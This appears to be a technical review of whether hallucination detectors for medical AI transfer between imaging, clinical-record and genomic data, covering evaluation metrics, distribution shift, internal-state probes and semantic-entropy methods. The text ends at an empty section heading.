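# Transfer of medical hallucination detectors between imaging, genomic and health-record data

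## What transfer of a hallucination detector means

Medical AI systems write radiology reports, discharge summaries and interpretations of genetic tests. Some of their statements, which researchers call hallucinations, are supported by neither the patient's data nor established medical fact. A hallucination detector is a procedure that scores an output, or one statement in it, for the risk of hallucination. Developers build a detector on one kind of data, the source. Transfer means using it on another kind, the target, and the open question is how much of its accuracy it keeps.

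A hallucination detector is difficult to transfer between these kinds of data because catching an error can require different evidence in each. If a model reports a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, from a clear chest X-ray, a checker needs the image to catch the error. If a model summarising a hospital stay tells the patient "We started you on Coumadin 5 mg", but the doctor's notes give no dose for Coumadin, a blood thinner, the checker needs the notes. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) use that sentence to instruct their annotators in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*. If a model recommends a drug for a tumour with a particular mutation and cites an article that does not exist, the checker needs to search the literature. *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* classes a citation as a hallucination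 if nobody can find such an article on the internet.

### What counts as a hallucination

All three errors are fabrications, meaning the output contains something it should not. Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained one language model in two ways to write discharge instructions, and their cases include both fabrications and omissions. In one case, the physician had changed several heart and blood-pressure drugs, but the version trained with a 21-word prompt produced no medication advice. In another, the version trained with a long, detailed prompt described a patient's vertigo correctly but added Valium, which the physician's instructions did not mention. A detector that scores statements can flag the Valium but not the missing medication advice, because an omission leaves no statement to score.

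According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Not all researchers distinguish omissions from hallucinations. *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization*, a study in which models ranked candidate genes for rare diseases, counts a gene missing from the ranking as a hallucination. Genes were missing in up to 56% of cases.

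A second distinction is between claims the input does not support and claims that are false. The patient may well have received 5 mg of Coumadin even though the notes do not record it. Hegselmann and colleagues therefore label unsupported, contradicted and incorrect facts separately. Their example of an incorrect fact is telling a patient with a newly diagnosed seizure that he can go on driving, which conflicts with general medical knowledge whatever the notes contain. Two annotators applied the scheme to 100 doctor-written summaries and marked 286 items. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that these usually should not count as errors, since doctors know things about a patient that are not in the notes.

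Other schemes draw the lines elsewhere:

- *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) gives one yes-or-no label to any response that is either unsupported or medically false.
- *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* files a negative examination reported as positive under "inaccuracy", and keeps "hallucination" for additions such as an invented follow-up appointment.
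- Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, include any misleading medical content that a model generates.

Imaging researchers have their own taxonomies, and *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) compares three of them. In *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, Heydari and Alavi (2026) reviewed the literature up to July 2026. They found no agreed definition of hallucination and noted that this makes results hard to compare.

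The definition of hallucination can change the measured rate more than the choice of model does. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026) used a language model to judge AI-written notes from 100 doctor–patient conversations. When the judge had to flag everything that nobody had said aloud, it marked 35.2% of claims as hallucinated. When it could accept reasonable clinical inference and consult a medical knowledge base, it marked 9.1% of claims in the same notes, compared with 10.4% for human annotators. This is a company's own study, and similar averages do not prove that the judge and the humans flagged the same claims.

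Summaries of genomic data tend to need checking for whether they are true, rather than whether the input supports them. Du, Nagy and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Grounding*, first asked four language models to summarise ten genetic variants without attaching any evidence. The input then supports almost nothing in the answer, so a genetics expert has to judge it against current knowledge, such as the variant database ClinVar. The errors included wrong verdicts on whether a variant causes disease and wrong counts of database entries. A detector trained to flag claims missing from clinical notes would learn a different label from one trained to flag false claims about a variant. If the first detector fails on genomic data, the change of label may be as much the cause as the change of data.

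### Scores, thresholds and how to measure them

In use, a detector is a score plus a threshold. *MAGIC* (2026), a detector for models that answer questions about medical images, is a compact example. It computes a list of features *F* from the way the model divides its attention between image and text, and turns them into a score:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top} F + b)$$

Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and the function σ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. The user picks a threshold, such as 0.5, and the system flags every answer that scores above it.

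Four measures recur in this literature. In this example, a detector scores five statements. It gives the two hallucinations 0.9 and 0.3, and the three correct statements 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The last column shows a useless detector that gives every statement 0.4, the true share of hallucinations.

| Measure | Definition | On the five statements | Constant score of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Chance that a random hallucination scores above a random correct statement | 4 of 6 pairs in the right order: 0.67 | 0.5 |
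| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) | Share of flagged statements that are hallucinations, averaged as the threshold drops to catch more of them | 1 of 1, then 2 of 4: average 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Brier score | Mean squared gap between score and truth (lower is better) | 1.03 ÷ 5 = 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Expected calibration error | Gap between mean score and actual error rate within groups of similar scores, weighted by group size (lower is better) | Groups below and above 0.5: 0.14 | 0 |

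AUROC also has a form based on ranks, which Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, use to find informative neurons inside medical language models. Sort all scores from lowest to highest and add up the ranks of the *n₁* hallucinations to get *R₁*. With *n₀* correct statements,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{R_1 - n_1(n_1+1)/2}{n_1 n_0}$$

In the example the hallucinations hold ranks 2 and 5, so the result is (7 − 3) ÷ 6, again 0.67.

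A low calibration error means little alone, because the constant detector has perfect calibration but cannot tell a good statement from a bad one. The floor for AUPR is the base rate, the share of statements that are hallucinated, so AUPR tends to rise where errors are common. *MAGIC* reports an example in one of its comparison methods, applied to the model MedGemma-4B. The method's AUROC falls from 0.81 on pathology questions to 0.77 on endoscopy questions, while its AUPR rises from 0.88 to 0.94. The AUPR probably rises because the base rate is higher on the endoscopy set, since the study counts any answer short of a perfect mark as a hallucination. Comparing AUPR across data types is therefore misleading without the base rates.

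### Four claims that go by the name of generalisation

The weakest claim of transfer is that a method works again after retraining on the target data. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) gives evidence for this claim. It reports results on text and on four benchmarks that combine images with text, where its method beats simpler probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations) by 2.1% on average. Its test of trained probes on unfamiliar data uses only text, with one set of questions for training and two others for testing, so no probe trained on text is tested on images.

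A stronger claim is that the trained weights work without further training. Results depend on how the new data differs from the training data. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on text from one language model typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC when tested on text from other models, with the task unchanged. Detectors seem to transfer less well when the subject matter changes. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that detectors trained on one domain do not generalise to others, and *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that none of the general-purpose detectors it examined beat chance on unfamiliar data.

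A detector with frozen weights can rank outputs as well as before on new data even when its original threshold no longer works. If all five scores in the example above were halved, their order would not change and AUROC would still be 0.67, but the highest score would be 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing. A hospital that installed this detector because of its AUROC would see no warnings and might wrongly conclude that there were no hallucinations.

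The remaining claim is that the predicted probabilities stay calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the statements with a score of 0.3 on the target data are hallucinations. The threshold can still work when the probabilities are off, as long as it still separates hallucinations from correct statements. Which claim matters depends on the use. Sorting a queue for human review needs only good ranking. Flagging statements automatically also needs a working threshold, and printing a risk beside a sentence needs calibrated probabilities.

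AUROC alone can support the claims about retraining and frozen weights, but it gives no information about the other two. Even for the first two, the evidence is usually narrow. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on 17 data sets, was created partly because most detectors had been tested on too few data sets to show whether they work elsewhere. Testing is similarly narrow in medical summarisation. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies, of which two tested their systems on data from an outside institution or population.

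### What changes between source and target

Statisticians describe such transfers using three kinds of distribution shift. Here, *x* stands for the features a detector receives, and *y* is 1 if a statement is a hallucination and 0 if it is correct. The detector's score estimates p(y = 1 | x), the probability of hallucination given those features.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while p(y|x) stays the same. A new scanner or a new template for clinical notes could cause this. The rule the detector learned still holds, but the detector now has to apply it to cases that were rare in its training data.

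In label shift, the base rate p(y) changes, but the distribution of features within hallucinations and within correct statements stays the same. Base rates vary widely in practice. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, gave ten vision-language models 1,000 questions about five types of medical image and found that performance depended substantially on the image type. In Vankadaru and colleagues' experiments, the base rate ranged from 21% for a general-purpose model to 57% for a medical one. In *HalluScan* (2026), which is not medical, it ranged from 2.5% to 93% across subject areas. Pure label shift does not change AUROC, but it disrupts calibration and changes the proportion of false alarms among the statements flagged at a fixed threshold.

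Concept shift, a change in p(y|x) itself, harms transfer the most because the same features now mean something else. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) illustrates this by comparing linear probes trained on different tasks. Each probe amounts to a direction in the space of a model's activations. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, and transfer worked only between well-aligned probes. Changing the definition of a hallucination has the same effect. When Augnito's judge began to accept clinical inference, the labels on many claims flipped although the notes had not changed.

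All three descriptions assume that *x* exists for both the source and the target data, but it may not exist for a new data type. *MAGIC*'s features depend on how attention divides between image and text, and a model that summarises a written record has no image to attend to. The formula for the score then lacks some of its inputs, and no correction for shift can supply them. A probe like Vankadaru and colleagues' is in principle more portable, because it uses one layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, and these exist for any input the model can accept. But a probe trained on an image model cannot simply move to a separate model that reads genomic data, because that model's layers may differ in size and will differ in what their activations represent.

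One way to avoid the problem is to train on several data types. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a detector trained on textual and visual evidence together, using pairs of responses that differ by a single planted hallucination. Such a detector may be useful in both settings, but its results cannot demonstrate transfer between them because it was trained on both.

### The direct test

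To settle whether detectors transfer between these data types, researchers would train a detector on one type, such as imaging, choose its threshold on held-out imaging examples, and then run it unchanged on health records and genomic data. They would repeat this with each of the other two types as the source. The results would form a three-by-three table, with same-type results on the diagonal and transfer results in the other six cells. Each cell needs the base rate and all four measures, along with the score of a detector retrained on the target data, to show how detectable hallucinations are in that data.

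In a frozen test, the feature scaling, the choice of layer and the direction of the score have to come from the source data, along with the weights. Vankadaru and colleagues, for example, rescale each feature to zero mean and unit variance and report the best layer from a scan of the whole model. When they rank neurons, they count an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, which is reasonable because a neuron that is reliably low for hallucinations is also informative. On target data, the same step would count a detector as successful even if it ranked hallucinations as less suspect than correct outputs. The same model should also produce the outputs for all three data types, and the labels should follow one definition of hallucination. Otherwise the table will mix the effects of several changes.

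No published study appears to have run this test across imaging, health records and genomic data. The closest work, by Vankadaru and colleagues, tests whether a detector trained on one prompt or answer format still works on another, but it uses only medical text.

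## Detectors that read the model's internal states

Probes are natural candidates for this test because they read activations, which a model produces for any input it can accept. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in a vision-language model, patches of an image. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of a few thousand numbers for every token, called its hidden state. Probes rely on the hypothesis that these numbers differ between grounded and fabricated statements, even when both read equally well.

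### How a probe is built

Developers build a probe in four steps:

1. They run the model on many inputs and keep its outputs.
2. They save the hidden states, or the attention weights, from a chosen layer and chosen tokens.
3. They label each output as correct or hallucinated, usually by having a person or another language model compare it with a reference.
4. They fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the saved numbers.

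The classifier is often a logistic regression, which gives each answer a score *s* = **w** · **h** + *b*, where **h** is the answer's hidden state. Training, as *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* describes it, makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\operatorname{mean}\bigl[\ln(1 + \exp(-y\,s))\bigr] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

The mean runs over all the training answers, and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Training therefore adjusts a direction **w** and a constant *b*, but not the language model, to put correct answers on one side of a boundary and incorrect ones on the other. The last term penalises large weights.

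The penalty matters because a hidden state has enough dimensions for a probe to memorise its training examples. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports this happening with 15,090 labelled responses. On hidden states from the largest model in the study, a probe with the default penalty had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data and 0.801 on test data. Compressing the hidden states to 512 dimensions raised the test AUROC to 0.894.

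The choices in step 2 also affect performance. In the same experiments, averaging over all the tokens of a response scored at least 0.07 higher than reading a single token, and reading the final layer instead of a middle one lowered the score by 0.05 to 0.08. Rathmayr and colleagues also accidentally used different numerical precision in training and use, and even this lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.16. Reusing a probe therefore requires all of these settings along with the weights.

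### Two probes for medical images

*ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a probe for chest X-ray reports. The vision-language model MedVersa writes the report, and the researchers split it into findings that each make a single claim. For example, "No evidence of pneumonia, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" becomes three findings. For each finding, the detector takes every token's hidden state at layer 16 and compresses it from 4,096 numbers to 1,024. A small attention module combines information across the tokens, and the detector averages the result and converts it to a hallucination risk between 0 and 1. The attention module raised AUROC only from 0.868 to 0.875.

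GPT-4o labeled each finding by comparing it with the radiologist's report on the same X-rays. Any finding the report did not fully support counted as a hallucination. If MedVersa described a real abnormality that the radiologist had seen but not written down, the label would be wrong.

Hardy and colleagues trained the detector on 231 patients from MIMIC-CXR, a database of chest X-rays and reports, and tested it on 58 other patients from the same database, where it reached an AUROC of 0.875. The AUROC was 0.896 for findings that would call for clinical action. The best competing method, RadFlag, reached 0.800. It checks whether a finding is consistent with what the model writes when it generates the report again.

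The detector's performance varied widely between findings, which these averages don't show. The researchers measured it with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed hallucinations and false alarms. Among the clinically relevant findings where the detector was most confident, F1 was 0.91 for those that mention pneumonia, 0.62 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 0.58 for tubes. A hospital whose patients have more tubes and collapsed lungs, such as one with a large intensive care unit, could get worse results with the same model and the same kind of image.

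*MAGIC* reads attention weights instead of hidden states. When a model produces a word, each of its attention heads spreads a fixed amount of weight over the earlier tokens. *MAGIC* separates the weight on the question from the weight on the image and measures how concentrated each part is. It uses the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. For *N* weights sorted from smallest to largest,

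$$\mathrm{Gini}(X) = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{N} i\,x_i}{N\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i} - \frac{N+1}{N}$$

If a head gives four tokens 0.25 each, the coefficient is 0. If it gives them 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the weighted sum is 3.4 and the coefficient is 6.8 ÷ 4 − 1.25, or 0.45. Each head produces one coefficient for text and one for image, so a model with *L* layers and *H* heads per layer produces 2 × *L* × *H* coefficients. A logistic regression turns them into a score.

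The hypothesis is that when a model hallucinates, its attention is concentrated on a few words of the question and spread diffusely over the image. The evidence is mixed. In MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, the five heads whose image attention best separated hallucinated answers from the rest all had more diffuse attention for the hallucinated ones. In LLaVA-Med-7B, another such model, two of the five showed the reverse. The differences were also small, at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier can handle this because it learns a separate weight for every head, but those weights are then specific to one model.

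Splitting the attention clearly helps. When the researchers computed one coefficient per head over all the attention, AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.72. With the split, it was as follows:

| Benchmark | Images | LLaVA-Med-7B | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | Radiology | 0.723 | 0.694 |
| PathVQA | Pathology | 0.857 | 0.834 |
| Kvasir-VQA-X1 | Endoscopy of the digestive tract | 0.894 | 0.846 |

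*MAGIC* beat four other attention-based methods in five of these six settings. But its training data included questions from all three benchmarks, so the table is evidence that the method works after training on each kind of image. It doesn't show whether weights trained on radiology questions would work on endoscopy.

Another weakness is that the labels come from GREEN, an automatic metric developed for radiology reports. To justify this use, *MAGIC* cites earlier validation by the endoscopy benchmark's creators, which leaves the pathology labels with less support. If GREEN makes systematic errors on pathology answers, the probe will learn to predict those errors, and a high AUROC will partly reflect its success at predicting them.

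### Frozen probes on new subjects

The experiments that tested a probe on new data without retraining it used general-purpose language models; neither medical result did this. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, the most systematic of these experiments, scores each neuron (a unit inside a layer) by multiplying its activation by the size of its outgoing weights. It then selects a small set of neurons that predict errors, using a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero.

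The study used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six subjects, with 1,000 questions per subject. For each model it trained a classifier on every subject and tested it on all six. The mean AUROC was 0.783 on the subject used for training and 0.563 on the others. All five models showed the gap, which ranged from 0.160 to 0.294. Averaged over the models, the results were:

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
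|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

Some individual transfers were worse than guessing. A classifier trained on code and tested on moral questions had an AUROC of 0.210 with one model. Reversing its scores would give 0.79, but nobody would know to do that without labels from the new subject. Some extreme values may also be noise, since some results come from as few as 26 test examples.

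The gap is hard to interpret because the tasks differ along with the subjects. The legal task is to choose the holding that fits a case, the financial task is to identify the sentiment of a sentence, and the code task is to decide whether a program has a security flaw. A drop in performance between two of them could come from the subject, the task or both. The study attributes the relatively good transfer between law and science to the structured reasoning that both require. But both benchmarks are also multiple-choice, and the shared answer format would explain the result just as well.

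The study also counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, including misreading the sentiment of a financial sentence, which is not the kind of fabricated claim that matters in a discharge summary. The classifiers may therefore have learned signs of difficulty with a particular task. In the same study, switching off the selected neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, which fits this explanation. At least at this scale, the neurons are correlated with errors but do not cause them, and there is no particular reason to expect that correlation to hold elsewhere.

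*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* compares the directions of probes to investigate why they fail. Its seven data sets cover general knowledge, arithmetic and other subjects, and the closest to medicine is BioASQ, a set of biology questions. Probes for two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and worked on each other's data. The BioASQ probe had no such match. Across all pairs, similarity of direction accounted for about a third of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost, so it is a useful but incomplete warning sign.

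The researchers also trained probes on more varied data, using every data set except the target, but still saw substantial losses in performance. They then built a probe for the target by combining the directions of the other six, using labelled target data to choose the mix, and this also fell short. For medicine, this suggests that training a probe on both X-rays and health records would not be enough to make it work on genomic data.

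Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found a signal so simple that one might expect it to transfer. They gave three language models correct and hallucinated answers to read, and averaged the hidden states of each group. The difference between the two averages is a single direction:

$$\delta = \mu_{\text{hallucinated}} - \mu_{\text{correct}}$$

Scoring an answer by its position along δ gave a mean AUROC of 0.834. Removing δ from the hidden states reduced the AUROC to 0.499, which is no better than chance. A well-regularised logistic regression on the full hidden states reached 0.952, and more complicated classifiers did no better.

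But the direction changed with the data. The mean cosine similarity of the δ directions between the three data sets was about 0.12, which is still above the 0.013 expected for two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* calls similarities below 0.5 "near-orthogonal", which seems a rather loose use of the term given how low chance similarity is. Two probes can have directions far more similar than chance would produce and still be of little use on each other's data.

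Lee and colleagues then adapted their probes with 500 labelled examples from the target. With Mistral-7B, the mean AUROC over six transfers was 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on the target. They describe this as rapid recovery, but for a hospital it would be a poor result for the effort, since a clinician may have to check 500 outputs against the source to produce the labels. The comparison also does not show how much the source data contributed, because it does not include a probe trained only on the same 500 examples.

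The direction may change because different kinds of hallucination occupy different directions, which is the explanation Lee and colleagues favour, or because the probe picked up the format of the data. Lee and colleagues split one data set into two halves by question category and found a similarity of 0.849 between the halves, about seven times the figure between data sets. However, the halves also share a question format and a way of writing wrong answers, so they would also look alike if the probe had picked up the format.

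A smaller experiment in the same paper matters more for practice. The main results use answers that the models read but did not write. When the researchers applied the resulting direction to 817 answers that one model had generated itself, AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance. This pilot covers only one model and one data set, but it suggests that medical detectors that learn from planted errors, such as LingSante MedGuard, can be excellent at finding those errors and still be useless on errors that a model makes itself.

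### Probes that recognise the data set

A probe can also score well without having learned much about hallucinations. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* found a clear case of this in RAGTruth, a benchmark of nearly 18,000 responses in which people marked the passages that the supplied text did not support. RAGTruth mixes question answering, summarisation and data-to-text, in which the model describes a structured record in JSON format. LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text responses, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries.

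A rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712 without using the content of any answer. ReDeEP, a leading detector that compares the model's use of the supplied text with its use of remembered knowledge, scored 0.733 in one version and 0.746 in another. Within the data-to-text task alone, the first version scored 0.395, worse than guessing. A linear probe on the hidden states also detected without error whether the prompt contained JSON. A detector trained on such activations can therefore easily learn to recognize the task instead of hallucinations.

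The detectors performed near chance when the shortcut was no longer available. The researchers trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and ran them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.56, depending on the detector and the part of RAGTruth used to train or tune it. ReDeEP does not train a classifier, but it also transferred poorly because its settings need tuning. On a third data set, Dolly, it scored 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth. Developers may therefore have fitted a detector to the source data even if they call it training-free.

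Mixing clinical data types would create the same shortcut. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of X-ray statements, 10% of them hallucinated, and statements about genetic variants, 50% of them hallucinated. A detector that gives every variant statement the same high score and every X-ray statement the same low score would have a pooled AUROC of 0.74, although it could not distinguish hallucinated statements from correct ones within either type. Researchers can detect this shortcut by reporting AUROC separately for each data type. Rathmayr and colleagues did so for the tasks in RAGTruth, and their best probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 on the pooled data to 0.859 when averaged over tasks.

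### Where probes kept working

That probe is also the best evidence that a detector can still work on new data without retraining. It scores the hidden states of an observer, a separate model from the one that wrote the response, as the observer reads the source text, the question and the finished response. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes for four different observers on RAGTruth and ran them unchanged on HaluEval, another hallucination benchmark. The ranges below cover the four observers.

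| Task | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on HaluEval, weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| Summarisation | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Dialogue | Not in RAGTruth | 0.682–0.804 |

On question answering, three of the four observers scored higher on the new data than on the old. On summarisation, scores fell by 0.10 to 0.17 even though the probes had seen summaries in training, so training on a task does not guarantee good transfer to new data for that task. These losses are still smaller than the collapse on SQuAD, which also followed training on RAGTruth. The observer probes average over the whole response and control memorisation, and the target data is different. Any of these may explain the smaller losses, but no experiment has tested them separately.

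On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, about 10% of which were hallucinated, the best observer's probe ranked them well (AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82) but had an F1 of only about 0.40 at the default threshold of 0.5. The F1 is low partly because false alarms lower it more when hallucinations are rare. Rathmayr and colleagues report that the default threshold was even further off on HaluEval, and they advise users whose base rate differs to set their own threshold.

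Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) ran a more controlled test in *CrossHallu* by changing only the language. They used 772 questions in English and in Arabic translation. Their detector was a small neural network trained on how hidden states and attention change from layer to layer, together with the model's token probabilities. How well it transferred depended heavily on the model. With Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on English scored 0.780 on Arabic, about the same as one trained on Arabic (0.776). With Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, the detector trained on English scored 0.433 on Arabic, compared with 0.789 for the one trained on Arabic.

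Alansari and colleagues also moved detectors between two Arabic data sets. With the model Aya, a detector trained on the translated questions scored 0.865 on the other set, higher than the 0.798 scored by a detector trained on that set itself. They suggest that the translated questions give a less noisy training signal. Each test set has only about 200 questions, so I would not read much into small differences, but the differences between models are too large to dismiss.

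The language tests were not fully frozen, because the researchers rescaled the features separately for each language before applying the detector. They did this because Arabic answers tend to have lower token probabilities. Rescaling needs no labels, but it needs a batch of outputs from the target. A hospital could collect this batch before switching on a detector, but it could not score its first output this way.

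A method for correcting hallucinations offers more indirect support. Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026), in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, take pairs of captions for the same image, one truthful and one hallucinated, and treat the difference between their hidden states as noise. For each direction *j* in the hidden states, they compare the variance of the truthful captions, *τⱼ²*, with the variance of the noise, *λⱼ*, and multiply the signal by

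$$\gamma_j = \frac{\tau_j^2}{\tau_j^2 + \lambda_j}$$

The filter shrinks directions dominated by noise and leaves the others almost unchanged. An additional exponent controls how strongly it acts. The paper builds the filter into the model's weights and reports fewer invented objects in image captions and fewer hallucinations in answers to video questions and in text dialogue.

This suggests that related distortions occur with images and text, but it does not show that a detector transfers, because the filter never scores an output. The dialogue experiments also used a different kind of language model, which has its own hidden states, so they support reusing the method more than reusing the same fitted filter.

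### From general text to clinical data

None of these frozen tests used clinical data, and Rathmayr and colleagues explicitly make no claim about medicine. The case for expecting failure in medicine rests on analogy. Moving from X-ray reports to discharge summaries or variant interpretations changes the input, the task, the length of the output and often the definition of a hallucination. That is more like moving from law to code than like translating the same questions into Arabic.

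The comparison could also be too pessimistic. If one model answered short questions in a single format about all three data types, moving a detector between them might resemble moving one from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, where probes did transfer. The neuron study cannot rule this out, because it never changed the subject while keeping the task the same. An experiment that did so would take less work than the full three-by-three test and would show how much of the loss comes from the clinical subject.

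*MAGIC* may transfer poorly to health records because its text features could mean something different there. Unlike its image features, they can be computed for a written record, and using them alone lowered AUROC by at most 0.05 on the image benchmarks, so a text-only version could run on health records. But while sharp attention to a few words can be a sign that the model is ignoring the picture in an image question, in a health record it may be a sign that the model has found the sentence that supports its claim. ReDeEP similarly treats strong attention to the supplied text as evidence against hallucination. If this holds for health records, weights trained on images would push some scores in the wrong direction.

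The scale of the Gini coefficient would also change, because longer inputs allow higher values. If all the attention falls on one of *n* tokens, the coefficient is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.9 for a question of 10 tokens and 0.999 for a record of 1,000. The frozen weights could therefore be applied to values outside their training range even if the model's attention patterns stayed the same. Rescaling the features, as Alansari and colleagues did for Arabic, might correct for this, but it could not correct a feature whose meaning had reversed.

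Closed models, which users reach only through a company's interface, do not expose hidden states or attention weights. A hospital that buys such a model must rely on the vendor to run detectors like ReXTrust or *MAGIC* on it. An observer can still check a closed model's output because it needs only the finished text and the source. Rathmayr and colleagues refitted their probes leaving out each of the six text-writing models in turn, and estimated that text from an unfamiliar model lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02.

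The observer must still be able to accept the evidence as input. A text-only observer can compare a discharge summary with the notes, but it cannot check a report against an X-ray. Checking the report would require an observer that accepts images, with a separately trained probe, because a probe fitted to one observer's hidden states does not work on another's.

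## Detectors that read uncertainty in the output

Uncertainty detectors use the probabilities a model gives to its words, or the differences between its repeated answers to the same question. The hypothesis is that a model's answers are stable when it has good evidence for them and vary when it does not. Any language model produces both signals, whether it is describing an X-ray, a patient's record or a genetic variant, so these detectors do not need a separate probe for each model's hidden states.

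### Token entropy and semantic entropy

Before it writes a token, a language model computes a probability *p* for every token in its vocabulary. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads these probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A detector computes the entropy of the token probabilities at each position in the answer and can then average the results. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.17 if one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, and 1.39 if all four have 0.25.

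Token entropy mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. A model may hesitate between "pleural effusion" and "fluid around the lung" and still be certain of the finding. Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings:

1. Ask the model the same question several times at a high temperature, a setting that makes its answers more varied.
2. Compare the answers in pairs, using a language model, and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
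3. Compute the share *P(C)* of each group *C*.
4. Take the entropy over the groups.

In the simplest version, discrete semantic entropy, a group's share is the number of answers in it divided by the total. Suppose a model answers a question about a chest X-ray ten times. Six answers mean pleural effusion, three mean pneumonia and one means that the X-ray is normal. With logarithms to base 10, the entropy is

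$$-(0.6\log 0.6 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.1\log 0.1) = 0.39$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 1 if they all had different meanings. *UniVRSE* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second version, which adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead of counting them.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, tested the counting version on two sets of radiology questions. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each question 15 times, which makes the maximum entropy 1.18, and rejected questions whose entropy was above a threshold. They set the thresholds at about half and a quarter of the maximum, so they did not tune them on either data set. The stricter threshold, 0.3, gave these results:

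| Data set | Model | Accuracy on all questions | Questions kept | Accuracy on questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med 2019 (teaching images) | GPT-4o | 59.0% | 305 of 500 | 79.0% |
| VQA-Med 2019 (teaching images) | GPT-4.1 | 63.2% | 373 of 500 | 76.1% |
| Images from routine examinations | GPT-4o | 34.0% | 29 of 206 | 48.3% |
| Images from routine examinations | GPT-4.1 | 34.5% | 126 of 206 | 45.2% |

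Accuracy rose in all four cases, although the rise for GPT-4o on the routine images was not statistically significant. However, the same threshold gave different accuracy on the two image sets. About four in five of the GPT-4o answers that passed the filter were right on the teaching images, compared with about half on the routine ones. A hospital that chose the threshold using the teaching images would have expected far more reliable answers on routine images than it got.

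The answer format also limits the score. A yes-or-no question normally allows only two groups, so its entropy cannot exceed log₁₀ 2, or 0.301. With 15 samples, a threshold of 0.3 would reject the question only if the answers split 7 to 8, and a threshold of 0.6 would never reject it. Either threshold would produce almost no warnings if moved from open questions about images to yes-or-no questions about health records.

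### RadFlag

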